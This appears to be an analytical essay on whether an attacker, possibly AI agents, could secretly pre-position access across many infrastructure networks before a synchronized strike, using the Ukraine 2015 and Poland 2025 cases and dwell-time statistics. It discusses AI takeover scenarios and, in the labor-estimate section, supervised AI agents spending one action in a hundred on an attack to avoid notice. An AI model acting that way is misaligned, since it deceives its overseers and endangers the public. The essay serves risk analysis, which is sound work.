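# Detection risk from preparing intrusions across many sectors before a synchronized strike

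## The scenario and the argument against it

A synchronized strike is a attack meant to disrupt many computer networks within minutes or hours, following a single plan. In its most feared form, the networks belong to several essential services, so a country loses electricity, water, telephones and banking on the same day. Writers on strategy have long discussed such an attack, often calling it a "cyber Pearl Harbor". More recently, writers on catastrophic AI risk have described versions carried out by an AI system, either as a tool that people use or as an agent that nobody controls.

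A standing objection to the scenario is that an attacker could not prepare the strike in secret. An intruder who wants to switch off many networks on one day normally has to be inside them beforehand, and defenders may find any one of those intrusions. Each added network and each added week of waiting gives them another chance, so with enough networks, discovery seems almost certain. The argument is partly right, but it combines several claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

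### Why the access has to come first

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer builds his account of cyber conflict on the fact that a cyberattack, unlike a bomb, has to make the target's own machines do the damage. *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) describes how the attacker must find a weakness in a system someone else designed, exploit it and gain control unnoticed, and then keep control until the effect occurs. Learning how an unfamiliar system works can take months. A hacker whose method fails cannot resort to force, as a spy at a locked door sometimes can. Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* starts from the same observation. As a review in Lawfare summarizes it, states that want offensive options have to intrude into other states' networks in advance. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a network so as to be able to disrupt it later.

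Synchronizing a strike lengthens the wait between gaining access and using it. Networks differ, so the intruder will be ready in some of them long before others, and the early footholds must sit idle until the last one is ready. The intruder can't strike each network as soon as it is ready, as a saboteur with one target could, because the first blackout would alert every other operator.

Some disruption needs little of this preparation. Flooding a service with outside traffic disables it for a while, and Maschmeyer (2022), in *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate*, counts such attacks among the low-intensity, lightly prepared activity that accompanied Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Timothy Neslony, who spent two decades in American cyber operations, challenges the argument more directly. Neslony (2026), in *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow*, blames the slowness on how the United States organized its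 cyber force, and expects AI agents to take over many of the time-consuming steps. But his cases are hostage recoveries and embassy evacuations. He puts the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and the attacks on Ukraine's power grid in a separate category of work that takes months or years to develop, and a strike on several essential services at once surely belongs there too.

### Four networks and one date

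Suppose an intruder wants to stop a region's water utility, electricity distributor, telephone company and largest bank on 1 September. Each belongs to a different sector, or branch of essential services. The United States recognizes sixteen sectors, and the State of Maine's list of them includes chemicals, dams, and water and wastewater.

On 1 March the intruder enters the water utility's office network. The intruder can read staff email there, but stopping a pump requires access to the utility's operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. NIST, the American standards institute, defines OT to include any programmable system that interacts with the physical environment or manages devices that do.

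The intruder's access must stay hidden from entry on 1 March until the planned strike on 1 September, a holding time of 184 days. If the intruder also enters the other three networks on 1 March, the plan requires 4 × 184 = 736 network-days of concealment. The detection rate is the chance that a defender discovers the intrusion in a given network on a given day. Defenders rely on the footprint, which is everything observable that the preparation leaves behind. It includes traces inside the targets, such as an odd log entry, and traces elsewhere, such as a rented server, a payment or a conversation between planners.

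On 10 May a technician at the water utility notices a log-in that no employee can account for, investigates, and concludes that an outsider is in the network. This is a discovery, meaning that a defender recognizes one intrusion as an intrusion. The dwell time, from the intruder's entry to the intruder's discovery, was 70 days. If the dwell time in any network is shorter than the planned holding time, the intruder has lost the secrecy that the plan required. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from the security firm Mandiant, gives a global median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11. Mandiant's investigations include both criminals who want immediate impact and spies who want to stay hidden as long as they can, so the median doesn't predict how long a patient saboteur would remain undiscovered.

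The technician's discovery does not by itself remove the intruder, who can still be in the utility's network weeks later. Eviction, which MITRE's *Evict* entry defines as removing an adversary from a network, is complete only when the intruder has lost access and cannot readily return. After spies used a tampered SolarWinds software product to reach their victims, the American cybersecurity agency CISA divided eviction into three phases in its *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*. Defenders first identify the intruder's activity and prepare the network, then remove the intruder and rebuild devices, and finally check that the removal worked.

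The discovery also does not reveal the plan, because campaign exposure requires somebody to link this intrusion to the others. The technician has seen only one intruder in one water company, which does not necessarily point to the bank.

### Scenarios that rely on such a strike

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise about a mass cyberattack by AI agents. RAND, an American policy research organization, held the exercises over two months starting in spring 2025. Of the fifty participants, seventeen were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They played the principals of the National Security Council, who advise the president in a crisis.

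In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water systems and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in game time, the players learn that autonomous AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack, and that they are spreading through digital systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents' motive is unknown.

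Most of the players' reasoning depended on who was behind the attack. An attack by China would be an act of war and might call for moves to forestall Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. A rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, and the United States could hardly do both. Smith and colleagues do not explain how the agents got into the pumps and vehicles, how long they had been there, or why no operator noticed. That is reasonable, since they designed the exercise to study the response. But the organizers told players to assume vulnerabilities comparable to today's unless the scenario specified otherwise. If detection is also comparable to today's, the scenario assumes that it failed everywhere at once before the game began, and the players did not have to explain why.

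The players noted that the government would have limited visibility into an AI's behavior on private networks and would depend on the owners and operators for information. This is one reason scattered intrusions could be discovered without exposing the whole campaign.

Andrew Faulhaber describes a similar scenario in *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He imagines the United States in 2030 with the power out, bank accounts out of reach, flights grounded, phone lines dead and hospitals on limited backup power. The government suspects a cyberattack but cannot identify the attacker. Faulhaber's proposals include a physical operations center where agencies could meet when digital communications degrade, and more sharing of threat intelligence before an attack. His scenario begins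 with the attacker already inside many networks, and he doesn't explain how it gained that access or kept it hidden. Near the end, though, he acknowledges that simultaneous effects become harder to produce as it becomes harder for an adversary or its AI systems to infiltrate many critical networks.

Most shorter treatments also leave out the risk of detection during preparation. Security Magazine, a trade publication, describes a single campaign that disrupts power, finance, communications and logistics together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes automated attacks on thousands of systems at once, with failures cascading through connected infrastructure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the broader criticism that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically omit the physical steps that would lead to the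 catastrophe. One exception is an essay on infrastructure attacks by BlueDot Impact, an organization that teaches AI safety. It assumes long hidden preparation and adds that every moment of lying dormant lowers the attacker's chance of success.

The objection starts from that remark, and a broader version appears in the debate over AI systems that escape human control. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that some experts find the catastrophic scenarios implausible, some because they think AI will never be capable enough and others because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behavior in time. The argument about pre-positioning applies this second reason to a specific case, which can be checked against actual intrusions.

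### The argument in six premises

Written out, it runs as follows.

1. The strike needs access to many networks.
2. The intruder must hold that access for some time.
3. Each held access has a real chance of discovery.
4. These chances are largely independent of one another, so they accumulate.
5. A discovery exposes the plan.
6. Exposure prevents the strike.

Maschmeyer comes closest to making this argument in print. In his trilemma, an attacker who increases an operation's speed, the intensity of its effects or control over those effects tends to lose some of the other two. Intensity includes scale, the number of targets affected. He argues that wider access raises the risk of discovery, and that the more systems an operation affects, the more likely a victim is to notice. He cites Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. It spread far beyond the plant, apparently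 by accident, and an antivirus firm in Belarus found it.

The strike may not require access to many networks. Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that he expects a major AI-enabled attack to hit one industry or a few specific targets, because it makes no sense to use up the best offensive resources on everything. Most of the argument would not apply to an attacker who did this, but the attacker would also give up the multi-sector strike. Faulhaber points out that telecommunications, finance, health care and transport rely heavily on electricity, so an attacker who still wanted to disrupt many sectors might need access to only a few power networks.

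Attackers need to hold access because secrecy, as Maschmeyer defines it in a later reply in Lawfare, means keeping access until the moment of effect without alerting the victim. Hurrying also carries risk. Russia's 2022 attempt on Ukraine's power grid reused code from 2016, and the defenders found the intrusion before it could produce an effect. Maschmeyer attributes the failure to insufficient preparation.

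*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when to use a cyber resource, meaning a way to exploit a weakness in a given target. It defines the resource's Persistence as the probability that it will still work in the next period if its owner leaves it unused. A resource with a constant Persistence of 0.8 a year has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of surviving two years unused. In the paper's worked example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from one to six. The owner does best to use a resource with a Persistence of 0.1 at once, whatever the stakes, but to wait for stakes of four or more if its Persistence is 1. Low Persistence is thus a reason to act early, which the planner of a synchronized strike cannot do because no access is useful to the plan until the others are ready.

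The model treats one resource at a time, however, and its benchmark for Persistence comes from unused software flaws. Only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two web browsers were independently rediscovered over three years, which puts Persistence close to 1. Unlike a flaw that an attacker merely knows about, a foothold inside a working network leaves traces at the target, so the chance of discovery in the third premise has to come from records of real intrusions. This difference also raises a doubt about the second premise, because an attacker who could store up unused flaws and enter every network late would have to stay undetected for far fewer network-days.

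If each of *n* intrusions has an independent chance *p* of being discovered, the chance that defenders discover at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This rises quickly with *n*, so even a modest *p* makes discovery nearly certain when there are enough intrusions. Maschmeyer states this result without the condition that the chances are independent. But if the intruder uses the same weakness to enter every network and the same blind spot hides the intruder in each, defenders may be little more likely to discover an intrusion across a hundred networks than in one.

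The last two premises concern what people do after a discovery. Maschmeyer holds that discovery of a subversive operation typically means failure, because the victim can delete the malware and repair the flaw. This is persuasive for a single target, but when there are many, the other victims must also learn of the discovery in time to act on it. Such knowledge does sometimes spread. Maschmeyer notes that the attention after the attack on the satellite operator Viasat at the start of the 2022 invasion gave security firms a reason to analyze the attackers' tools, which spoiled them for future use, though only after the damage was done. Defenders may also misjudge what they have found. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma* essay observes that a state which detects an intrusion could read it as the prelude to an attack or as mere contingency planning. The same question arose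 when Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group, was discovered inside American infrastructure.

The six premises support two conclusions that sound alike. The strong conclusion is that defenders will recognize any preparation for the strike as such and stop it. This requires all six premises, and the last two must hold before the strike date. The weak conclusion is that defenders will detect at least one of the many intrusions. The first four premises are enough for this, and the fourth need not hold strictly, provided the intrusions are not all found or all missed together.

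A good deal of evidence could therefore establish the weak conclusion without supporting the strong one. In the four-network plan, the technician's discovery on 10 May already makes the weak conclusion true. But suppose the water utility then removes the intruder and records the incident as an ordinary break-in. The intruder still has access to the other three networks, and on 1 September the region loses electricity, telephone service and its bank.

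## How many networks a strike needs and how long access must be held

The RAND exercise and Faulhaber's scenario don't specify how many networks a strike needs or how long access must be held. The best available figures come from two real synchronized strikes, one in Ukraine in 2015 and one in Poland in 2025. Investigators later worked out which networks the intruders had entered in each strike and, less reliably, when they had entered them.

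### Ukraine, 23 December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, and about 225,000 customers lost power. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with staff, reports that the attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other. Engineers restored power in about six hours by operating the substations by hand, but more than two months later they still could not operate the breakers remotely.

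The intruders had entered more networks than they disrupted. The American team that investigated the attack learned of intrusions at three more organizations, some in other sectors, where operations continued as normal. That makes six networks, but the team relied on interviews and could not examine the technical evidence, and the true number may be higher. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by a security training institute and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center, describes a broader campaign to gain access to many Ukrainian organizations.

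Estimates of the holding time differ by more than a year. SANS and E-ISAC concluded that gaps in the companies' defenses would have let the intruders stay for six months or more. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the earliest groundwork to May 2014, 575 days before the strike. But that month, one of the companies only received a malicious email, part of a campaign aimed at Ukraine's railway administration. The laboratory's analysts judge that such emails probably provided the first access, but they aren't sure which one did. Another wave of emails reached a utility in western Ukraine at the end of March 2015. If that wave provided the first access, the holding time was about nine months.

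These uncertainties change the number of network-days by a factor of more than six. The total is 3 × 180 = 540 if the intruders held only the three distribution companies for 180 days each, and 6 × 575 = 3,450 if they held all six organizations for 575 days each. Over those 575 days, Idaho National Laboratory counts 34 signs of the intrusion that staff had a good chance of noticing, yet the strike went ahead.

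The attackers had hidden access to several networks for six months or more, but the outage they caused lasted only hours. SANS and E-ISAC rate its impact on the power system as low because it was short and reached a very small share of Ukraine's electricity consumers, although they expect that the affected companies would rate it as high or critical.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, described these attacks a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. In August 2026, its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed another victim, a smaller heat and power plant serving about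 50,000 residents. The Hacker News reports that investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska names Static Tundra, a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security firms ESET and Dragos name Sandworm, another Russian state group, with moderate confidence.

| Date in 2025 | Place | What the intruders did |
|---|---|---|
| March to May | Large plant | Left the first traces of their presence |
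| July | Large plant | Copied the database of user accounts, then went quiet |
| Late in the year | Large plant | Became active again |
| 8 December | Some of the farms | Changed settings on control computers |
| 18 December | Smaller plant | Began exploring the plant's network |
| 25 December | Some farms and the smaller plant | Tried to log in to controllers or connected to them |
| 29 December | All targets | Carried out the strike |

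The strike largely failed. At the large plant, security software blocked the intruders' destructive program after it started on more than 100 machines, and a modified version failed later the same day. At the farms, the intruders cut communication with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the smaller plant, they stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The operators responded quickly enough that no customer lost heat or power.

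CERT Polska reports that the intruders had enough access to the farms to put their generation at risk. But even if all 30 had stopped generating, the Polish power system would have remained stable. An attacker can therefore reach dozens of networks in a country's most important sector without being able to cause a blackout. Losing 30 large power stations would have affected the system far more, so a count of networks means little without knowing how much each one supplies.

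Holding times varied greatly within this one strike. The first traces at the large plant date from seven to ten months before the strike, but CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was behind the activity in spring and in late 2025. If different groups were responsible, the attackers may have held access there for a much shorter time. At the farms, the earliest datable change came 21 days before the strike, but the intruders had destroyed many of the logs and may have entered long before that. At the smaller plant, which the intruders reached from a wind farm they had already entered, the interval was 11 days.

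For this reason, multiplying the number of networks by the longest holding time can greatly overstate the exposure. If the intruders held each of the 30 farms in Poland for 21 days, the total exposure was 630 network-days. Holding the three Ukrainian distribution companies for 575 days each would come to 1,725. On those figures, the intruders in Poland reached ten times as many networks with little more than a third of the exposure. The missing logs could overturn this comparison, but not the date for the smaller plant, which investigators reconstructed from a mobile operator's records and the plant's own network logs.

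The number of known victims is also a minimum. The turbine at the smaller plant stopped during maintenance work, so the company assumed a contractor had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska treated the event as a possible cyberattack because it knew about the other attacks. Without that decision, the public record of the strike would list only one heat and power plant.

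### Why physical effects usually need preparation at each site

Office networks resemble each other because most companies buy the same operating systems and email software. OT differs more from site to site because engineers choose controllers, wiring and safety equipment to suit a particular process and adapt them over decades. An intruder has to learn which device runs which pump or breaker, what will happen when it stops, and whether the staff can switch it back on.

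SANS and E-ISAC considered this kind of learning the strongest capability of the intruders in Ukraine, ahead of their choice of tools. The intruders followed the same general approach at all three companies but varied their tactics to match each one's defenses and equipment. An attacker who has to learn and adapt to every network needs more time or more people for each one added. The intruder also needs access to explore a network, so time spent exploring counts toward the holding time.

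The Polish strike suggests that standard equipment reduces this work. Many of the farms used the same devices, and the intruders partly automated the damage. However, their attempts to damage control computers failed where the passwords were different. At the smaller plant, the intruders studied the network for about a week and then stopped a turbine, but they failed to reach some of the plant's motor drives. CERT Polska judges that the most likely reason was incomplete reconnaissance. Tailored preparation seems necessary for most physical effects, but at a small plant it can take days instead of months.

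Some equipment takes even less preparation. Joshi (2026), in *Why the old approach to cyberattacks no longer works*, cites a July 2026 warning from American authorities about attackers who had manipulated industrial controllers in water, energy and municipal systems. The controllers were directly reachable from the internet. An attacker who can reach a device this way may not need to hold access to it at all, which weakens the second premise for such devices. However, the reported harm was operational disruption and financial loss, and nobody has shown that an attacker could disable a whole sector through exposed devices.

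### Fragmented sectors need more targets

Both strikes hit essentially one sector. The Polish manufacturer was an opportunistic target unconnected to the other victims, and the Ukrainian organizations in other sectors kept running. An attacker who also wanted to stop water, communications and finance would have to repeat the preparation in companies with different owners, equipment and staff.

The Ukrainian attack cut off 225,000 customers of three companies, an average of 75,000 per network. At that rate, as a rough first estimate, cutting off ten million customers would take about 133 networks. Targeting larger utilities would reduce the number, but they can usually afford better defenses.

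Water supply is more fragmented than electricity. The US has close to 170,000 drinking water and wastewater systems, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony for the auditing arm of the US Congress. Many serve places such as schools or campgrounds. Nearly 49,500 are community water systems, which serve the same residents all year and supply more than 324 million people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025).

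An attacker could ignore most community water systems, because four-fifths of them are small and together serve only 7.3 percent of the people served. The systems that each serve at least 10,000 people number about 4,500, less than 9.2 percent of the total, and supply 83.7 percent of the people. WaterISAC's *EPA Report* (2024) describes a federal assessment of 1,062 systems that together serve more than 193 million people.

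Even so, an attacker would need access to many systems. Those 1,062 systems serve an average of about 182,000 people each. To cut off a tenth of everyone who relies on a community water system, an attacker would need about 180 systems of that size, or fewer if they were all in the largest cities. That count covers only water in one country, and the attacker would still have to break into electricity, telephone and bank networks.

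### Cascades reduce the number

The usual reply is that an attacker does not need to disable every network directly, because failures spread. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity without any cyberattack. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, found that voltage had risen quickly and power plants had disconnected one after another. The engineering site Digital Substation reports that the cascade took about 90 seconds and that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The failure also spread to transport. The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* describes paralyzed cities and people stranded on trains.

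An attacker who could set off such a cascade deliberately might need very few targets. In 2014 journalists obtained a study by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the American grid regulator. TIME's *U.S. Could Be Plunged Into Blackout by Minimal Attacks* reports that the commission found a coordinated attack on nine of the country's 55,000 transmission substations could, on the right day, cause a blackout from Los Angeles to New York. Physics Today's *Tighter control of grid security information urged* gives the total as 45,000 and describes the work as a modeling study. A model can estimate the effects of losing nine substations, but not whether an intruder could disable them through their computers.

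An attacker planning for a cascade may need to hold access to fewer networks but for longer, because a grid is most fragile when demand is high and spare capacity is low, and the attacker can't choose when that happens. Nine networks held for a year come to 3,285 network-days, about the same as 50 networks held for 66 days. An attacker who must strike on a fixed date, perhaps to coincide with a military operation, can't count on the grid being fragile then.

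Cascades also tend to be short. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge published a scenario in which malicious software damages 50 generators, a tenth of the capacity on the grid that serves the eastern United States. The whole grid loses power, half of the supply is back within three days, and restoring 90 percent takes three weeks. Those durations look too long, because most power plants that shut down without damage could restart within about a day, leaving only the damaged tenth missing. Keeping half of the supply off for weeks would require damage to at least 250 generators of the same average size, and experts disagree about whether a cyberattack can destroy a large generator. Operators might prolong the outage by keeping undamaged plants off for fear of a second attack, but the attacker would then be depending on the operators' decision.

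Dependence between sectors also reduces the number of targets a strike needs. Faulhaber describes reliance on electricity, and Hinchman notes that hospitals need water for patient care and power plants need it for steam and cooling. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) add in *SoK* that infrastructure operators who use the same AI models or software could fail together without being physically connected. They base this on a survey of the literature and do not measure how often it happens. Their argument also covers suppliers, since one compromised supplier can expose many otherwise independent organizations.

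Fragmentation and cascades can both be real because they matter for disruptions of different lengths. An attack on a few well-chosen electricity targets could plausibly cascade and disrupt several sectors for a day. Cascades are much less useful for causing lasting disruption, since engineers can restart undamaged equipment and many essential services have some backup power. The longer the attacker wants the disruption to last, the more networks they have to enter directly.

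### How much work an operation takes

How long an attacker must hold access also depends on how quickly they can do the work. In 2023 a research fellowship on AI risk produced an early estimate that a major operation by a state-linked group takes at least 10,000 hours of skilled labor. The author started with the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Technology executives had told the US Senate that it involved at least 1,000 engineers, but their companies had been victims, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The author assumed 200 people working 40 hours a week for the equivalent of eight weeks, or 200 × 40 × 8 = 64,000 hours. The author then used 10,000 hours as a lower bound because building a large network of rented or hijacked servers seemed likely to take at least that much work by itself.

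The estimate then converts labor into calendar time for a group of AI agents. The calendar time is *T* = *W* / (*N* × *V* × *F*), where *W* is the work in human hours, *N* is the number of agents, *V* is their speed compared with a human, and *F* is the share of their actions that serves the attack. One worked example, with *W* set at 10,000 hours, follows.

| Agents (*N*) | Speed (*V*) | Share of effort (*F*) | Calendar time (*T*) |
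|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 2,000 hours |

The calendar time is 83 days, or just under 12 weeks. The author assumes that the agents are supposed to be doing other work for people who supervise them, so they devote only one action in a hundred to the attack to avoid notice. If the same agents escaped supervision and spent all their effort on the attack, the calendar time would fall to 20 hours. The result therefore depends far more on how closely people oversee the agents than on any plausible error in the estimate of their speed.

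The calculation helps show which factors matter, but its inputs are guesses. It also measures total working time rather than how long the attacker must hold access. The author expected most of the work to come before entry, in studying targets and acquiring servers, when the attacker has no access to hide. An attack that took 83 days to prepare might need hidden access for only the last few days.

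Evidence published in 2026 suggests that 10,000 hours per target is too high an estimate. The intruders stopped the turbine at the smaller Polish plant 11 days after they began exploring. To fit 10,000 hours into 11 days, an attacker would need about 114 people working eight hours a day, which is implausible for a plant of that size. However, the intruders already had access to the wind farm from which they reached the plant, and some of what they did at the plant matched what they did at the farms. The estimate could still be roughly right for a whole campaign, if the first few targets take many hours and each similar target after them takes far fewer.

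AI also reduces the human labor needed to prepare an attack. CERT Polska found that a language model had probably written part of the destructive script the intruders used against the manufacturer, and AI agents have become far more capable at this kind of work since 2023. Faster preparation matters most for the second premise if an attacker can prepare many networks in parallel. With enough agents working at once, the first and last networks could be ready within days of each other, so the attacker would not have to hold the early footholds for long while finishing the rest.

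### A low, a middle and a high case

No public record describes a successful strike on several sectors at once, so any figures for one are extrapolations. The cases below cover the plausible range.

| Case | Networks | Holding time | Network-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 14 days | 140 |
| Middle | 50 | 180 days | 9,000 |
| High | 1,000 | 365 days | 365,000 |

The low case relies on a cascade. The number of networks comes from the American grid model, and the holding time is slightly longer than the 11 days at the smaller Polish plant. The attacker has to find the right ten networks and prepare them all in the time it took to prepare a small heating plant, and the grid has to be fragile at some point in the same two weeks. If the Iberian blackout is a guide, most of the power would be back within a day.

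The middle case is closer to the scenario most writers have in mind. It assumes about a dozen targets in each of four sectors, chosen for their size, and uses the shorter estimate of how long attackers held access in Ukraine. That number of networks is not far beyond what attackers have managed, since the intruders in Poland struck at least 33 sites on one day. But most of those sites were small and similar, while the middle case requires about fifty important ones with different equipment.

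The high case describes an attacker who wants to stop services directly across a large country, without relying on cascading failures. The 1,062 largest American water systems alone would exceed its count of networks. Its one-year holding time falls between the estimates of six months and 575 days for Ukraine. The attacker would have to manage about thirty times as many networks as in Poland, so this case is best read as what a lasting national disruption might require if failures did not spread.

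Two adjustments apply to all three cases. The table assumes that the attacker enters every network on the first day. If the attacker enters them at a steady pace until the strike, the average holding time halves, and the middle case falls from 9,000 to about 4,500 network-days. The attacker will also lose some access before the strike when companies replace equipment, change passwords or repair flaws, so it needs more networks at the start. An attacker that expects to lose a fifth of its networks and needs 50 on the day has to begin with about 63.

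## What dwell-time and detection statistics measure

A strike that needs 9,000 network-days of concealment could be hopeless or fairly easy to prepare, depending on how often defenders find an intruder who is trying to stay hidden. Nobody publishes that rate. The closest substitute is dwell time, which security firms report every year from the break-ins they investigate. These figures are limited evidence for the third premise, that each access an attacker holds has a real chance of discovery, because they include only the intruders whom somebody noticed, many of whom were in a hurry.

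### Where Mandiant's fourteen days come from

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours that the firm spent investigating targeted attacks in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, so half of the intrusions went undetected for longer than that.

Some kinds of intrusion last far longer. Espionage cases had a median dwell time of 122 days, as did cases of North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders plant on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average. Most of that equipment can't run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers. The espionage and BRICKSTORM figures are the ones to compare with a planned strike, because an IT worker with a real job and password isn't much like a saboteur.

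The overall median dwell time fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 days in 2023, according to SecurityWeek. Reed (2023) reports 16 days for 2022, a record low at the time. Better detection surely explains part of the decline, but the median also falls if a firm's caseload shifts toward quick extortion, even if defenders are no faster at detecting intrusions.

The recent rise in dwell time from 11 to 14 days shows how much the figure depends on the mix of cases. Mandiant attributes most of the rise to espionage and North Korean workers. Between 2024 and 2025, espionage groups doubled from 8 to 16 percent of the attacking groups that Mandiant observed, while financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 percent. Slightly fewer intrusions were discovered within a week, and more lasted between a week and six months.

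Who notices the intruder also makes a difference. In 2025, organizations found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases and heard from an outside party in 34 percent. In the remaining 14 percent, the attacker told them. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a median of about 9 days when an organization's own staff noticed and 25 days when an outsider did. For 2024, Kutscher (2025), in *M-Trends 2025*, gives 10 and 26 days, and 5 days when the attacker made contact. (Help Net Security's figure for outside notification in 2024 is 11 days, probably a confusion with the overall median.)

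Both medians fell by a day, and staff found a larger share of the intrusions themselves, which is faster. Yet the overall median rose by three days. This is possible because the median of a whole group is not an average of the medians of its parts. The attackers who announced themselves may have waited longer than in 2024, or the distribution of times within each group may have changed. A three-day change in the overall median is therefore weak evidence about whether defenders are getting better or worse.

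### Other firms report shorter times

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports a median dwell time of three days across 661 cases that the British security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Unit 42, the investigative arm of the American company Palo Alto Networks, reported a median of seven days for 2024, down from 13 in 2023 and 26.5 in 2021, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025).

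Differences between Sophos's and Mandiant's customers explain much of the gap between their figures. In Sophos's data, 84 percent of the organizations have fewer than 1,000 employees, and 69 percent of the cases come from customers who already pay Sophos to monitor their networks. The median dwell time for monitored customers was two days. For customers who called in Sophos's investigators to respond to an incident, it was five days, or six in cases without ransomware.

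That last figure had been 11.5 days a year earlier, but defenders probably did not become almost twice as fast in one year. Sophos had begun to sell its investigators' time by the hour, which made small inquiries affordable. It also saw four times as many attempts to misuse business email accounts, and it suspects that the new service explains the increase. If many of those small cases also had short dwell times, the service would have lowered the median without any improvement in detection.

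Readers can easily mistake the time from entry to data theft for dwell time. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) leads with a figure of 72 minutes for the fastest cases, which measures how quickly those attackers worked rather than how long they went unnoticed.

### Industrial sites

The SANS Institute, the training organization that studied the Ukrainian blackout, publishes a useful annual survey on OT security. For *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, Christopher (2025) surveyed 330 professionals, of whom 22 percent (about 73 people) reported an incident in the previous twelve months. The table gives the time from compromise to detection.

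| Time to detection | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 27% |
| 6 to 24 hours | 22% |
| 2 to 7 days | 14% |
| 8 to 30 days | 8% |
| 1 to 3 months | 8% |
| 4 to 6 months | 3% |
| 7 months or more | 6% |
| Unknown | 13% |

The median is about one day. It would be surprising if this meant that industrial sites were much better defended than Mandiant's clients, because only 49 percent of the respondents had any detection tools made for OT, and only 13 percent said they could follow an attack from first entry to its effect on equipment. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the same 13 percent for the following year.

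A likelier explanation is that many of these incidents were impossible to miss. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 72 percent of incidents in the 2026 survey stopped a facility or system. Staff notice when a production line stops, but they have much less reason to notice an intruder who has not disrupted anything. In 2025, 15 percent of respondents did not know whether they had had an incident.

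The share of incidents that defenders caught within 24 hours fell from roughly 60 percent in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Organizations Faster at Detecting OT Incidents, but Response Still Lacking*, to 49 percent in 2025 (Christopher) and 41 percent in 2026 (Zorz). Zorz puts the 2025 share at more than half and calls 2026 the first slowdown on record, but by Christopher's figure the decline began in 2025. The 2025 result is based on only about 73 incidents, so chance alone could have moved it by ten points in either direction, and the trend is uncertain.

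The number of incidents is also hard to interpret. Muncaster reports that 34 percent of organizations had an incident in 2026, up from 22 percent. Attackers may have become more active, but Robert M. Lee, a SANS instructor, says in the 2025 survey that people in the field find more when they look more. Some of the increase could therefore come from better searching.

### Many intruders reveal themselves

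Sophos reports that attackers stole data a little over three days after an attack began and were detected 1.87 hours later. In cases like these, dwell time mostly measures how long the attacker needed to complete the attack, because defenders noticed the intrusion when the attacker did something conspicuous, or shortly afterward.

An intruder waiting for a strike date has no reason to do anything as conspicuous as stealing data in bulk or demanding a ransom, and does no damage until the last day. Dwell times from theft and extortion cases are therefore too short to represent this intruder. The bias would be smaller for a saboteur who had to explore each site at length, because exploration also leaves traces.

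Ransomware is the clearest case, because attackers have to tell the victim in order to collect a ransom. In 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the organization first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. But ransomware made up only 13 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 14 days and 122.

Excluding ransomware would probably raise the median dwell time by days or weeks at most, not months. If all 13 ransomware cases in a sample of 100 were shorter than the median, removing them would leave 37 cases below the old median and 50 above it. The new median would be the dwell time that about 56 of the original 100 cases fell below. Extortionists who only steal data matter about as much, since the attacker revealed the intrusion in 14 percent of all cases, and ransomware accounts for only about 6 of those 14 percentage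 points (0.13 × 0.44).

### Intrusions that nobody finds

A firm can investigate an intrusion only after somebody has discovered it. The published median dwell time therefore covers only discovered intrusions, and it would be the same if there were ten times as many undiscovered ones.

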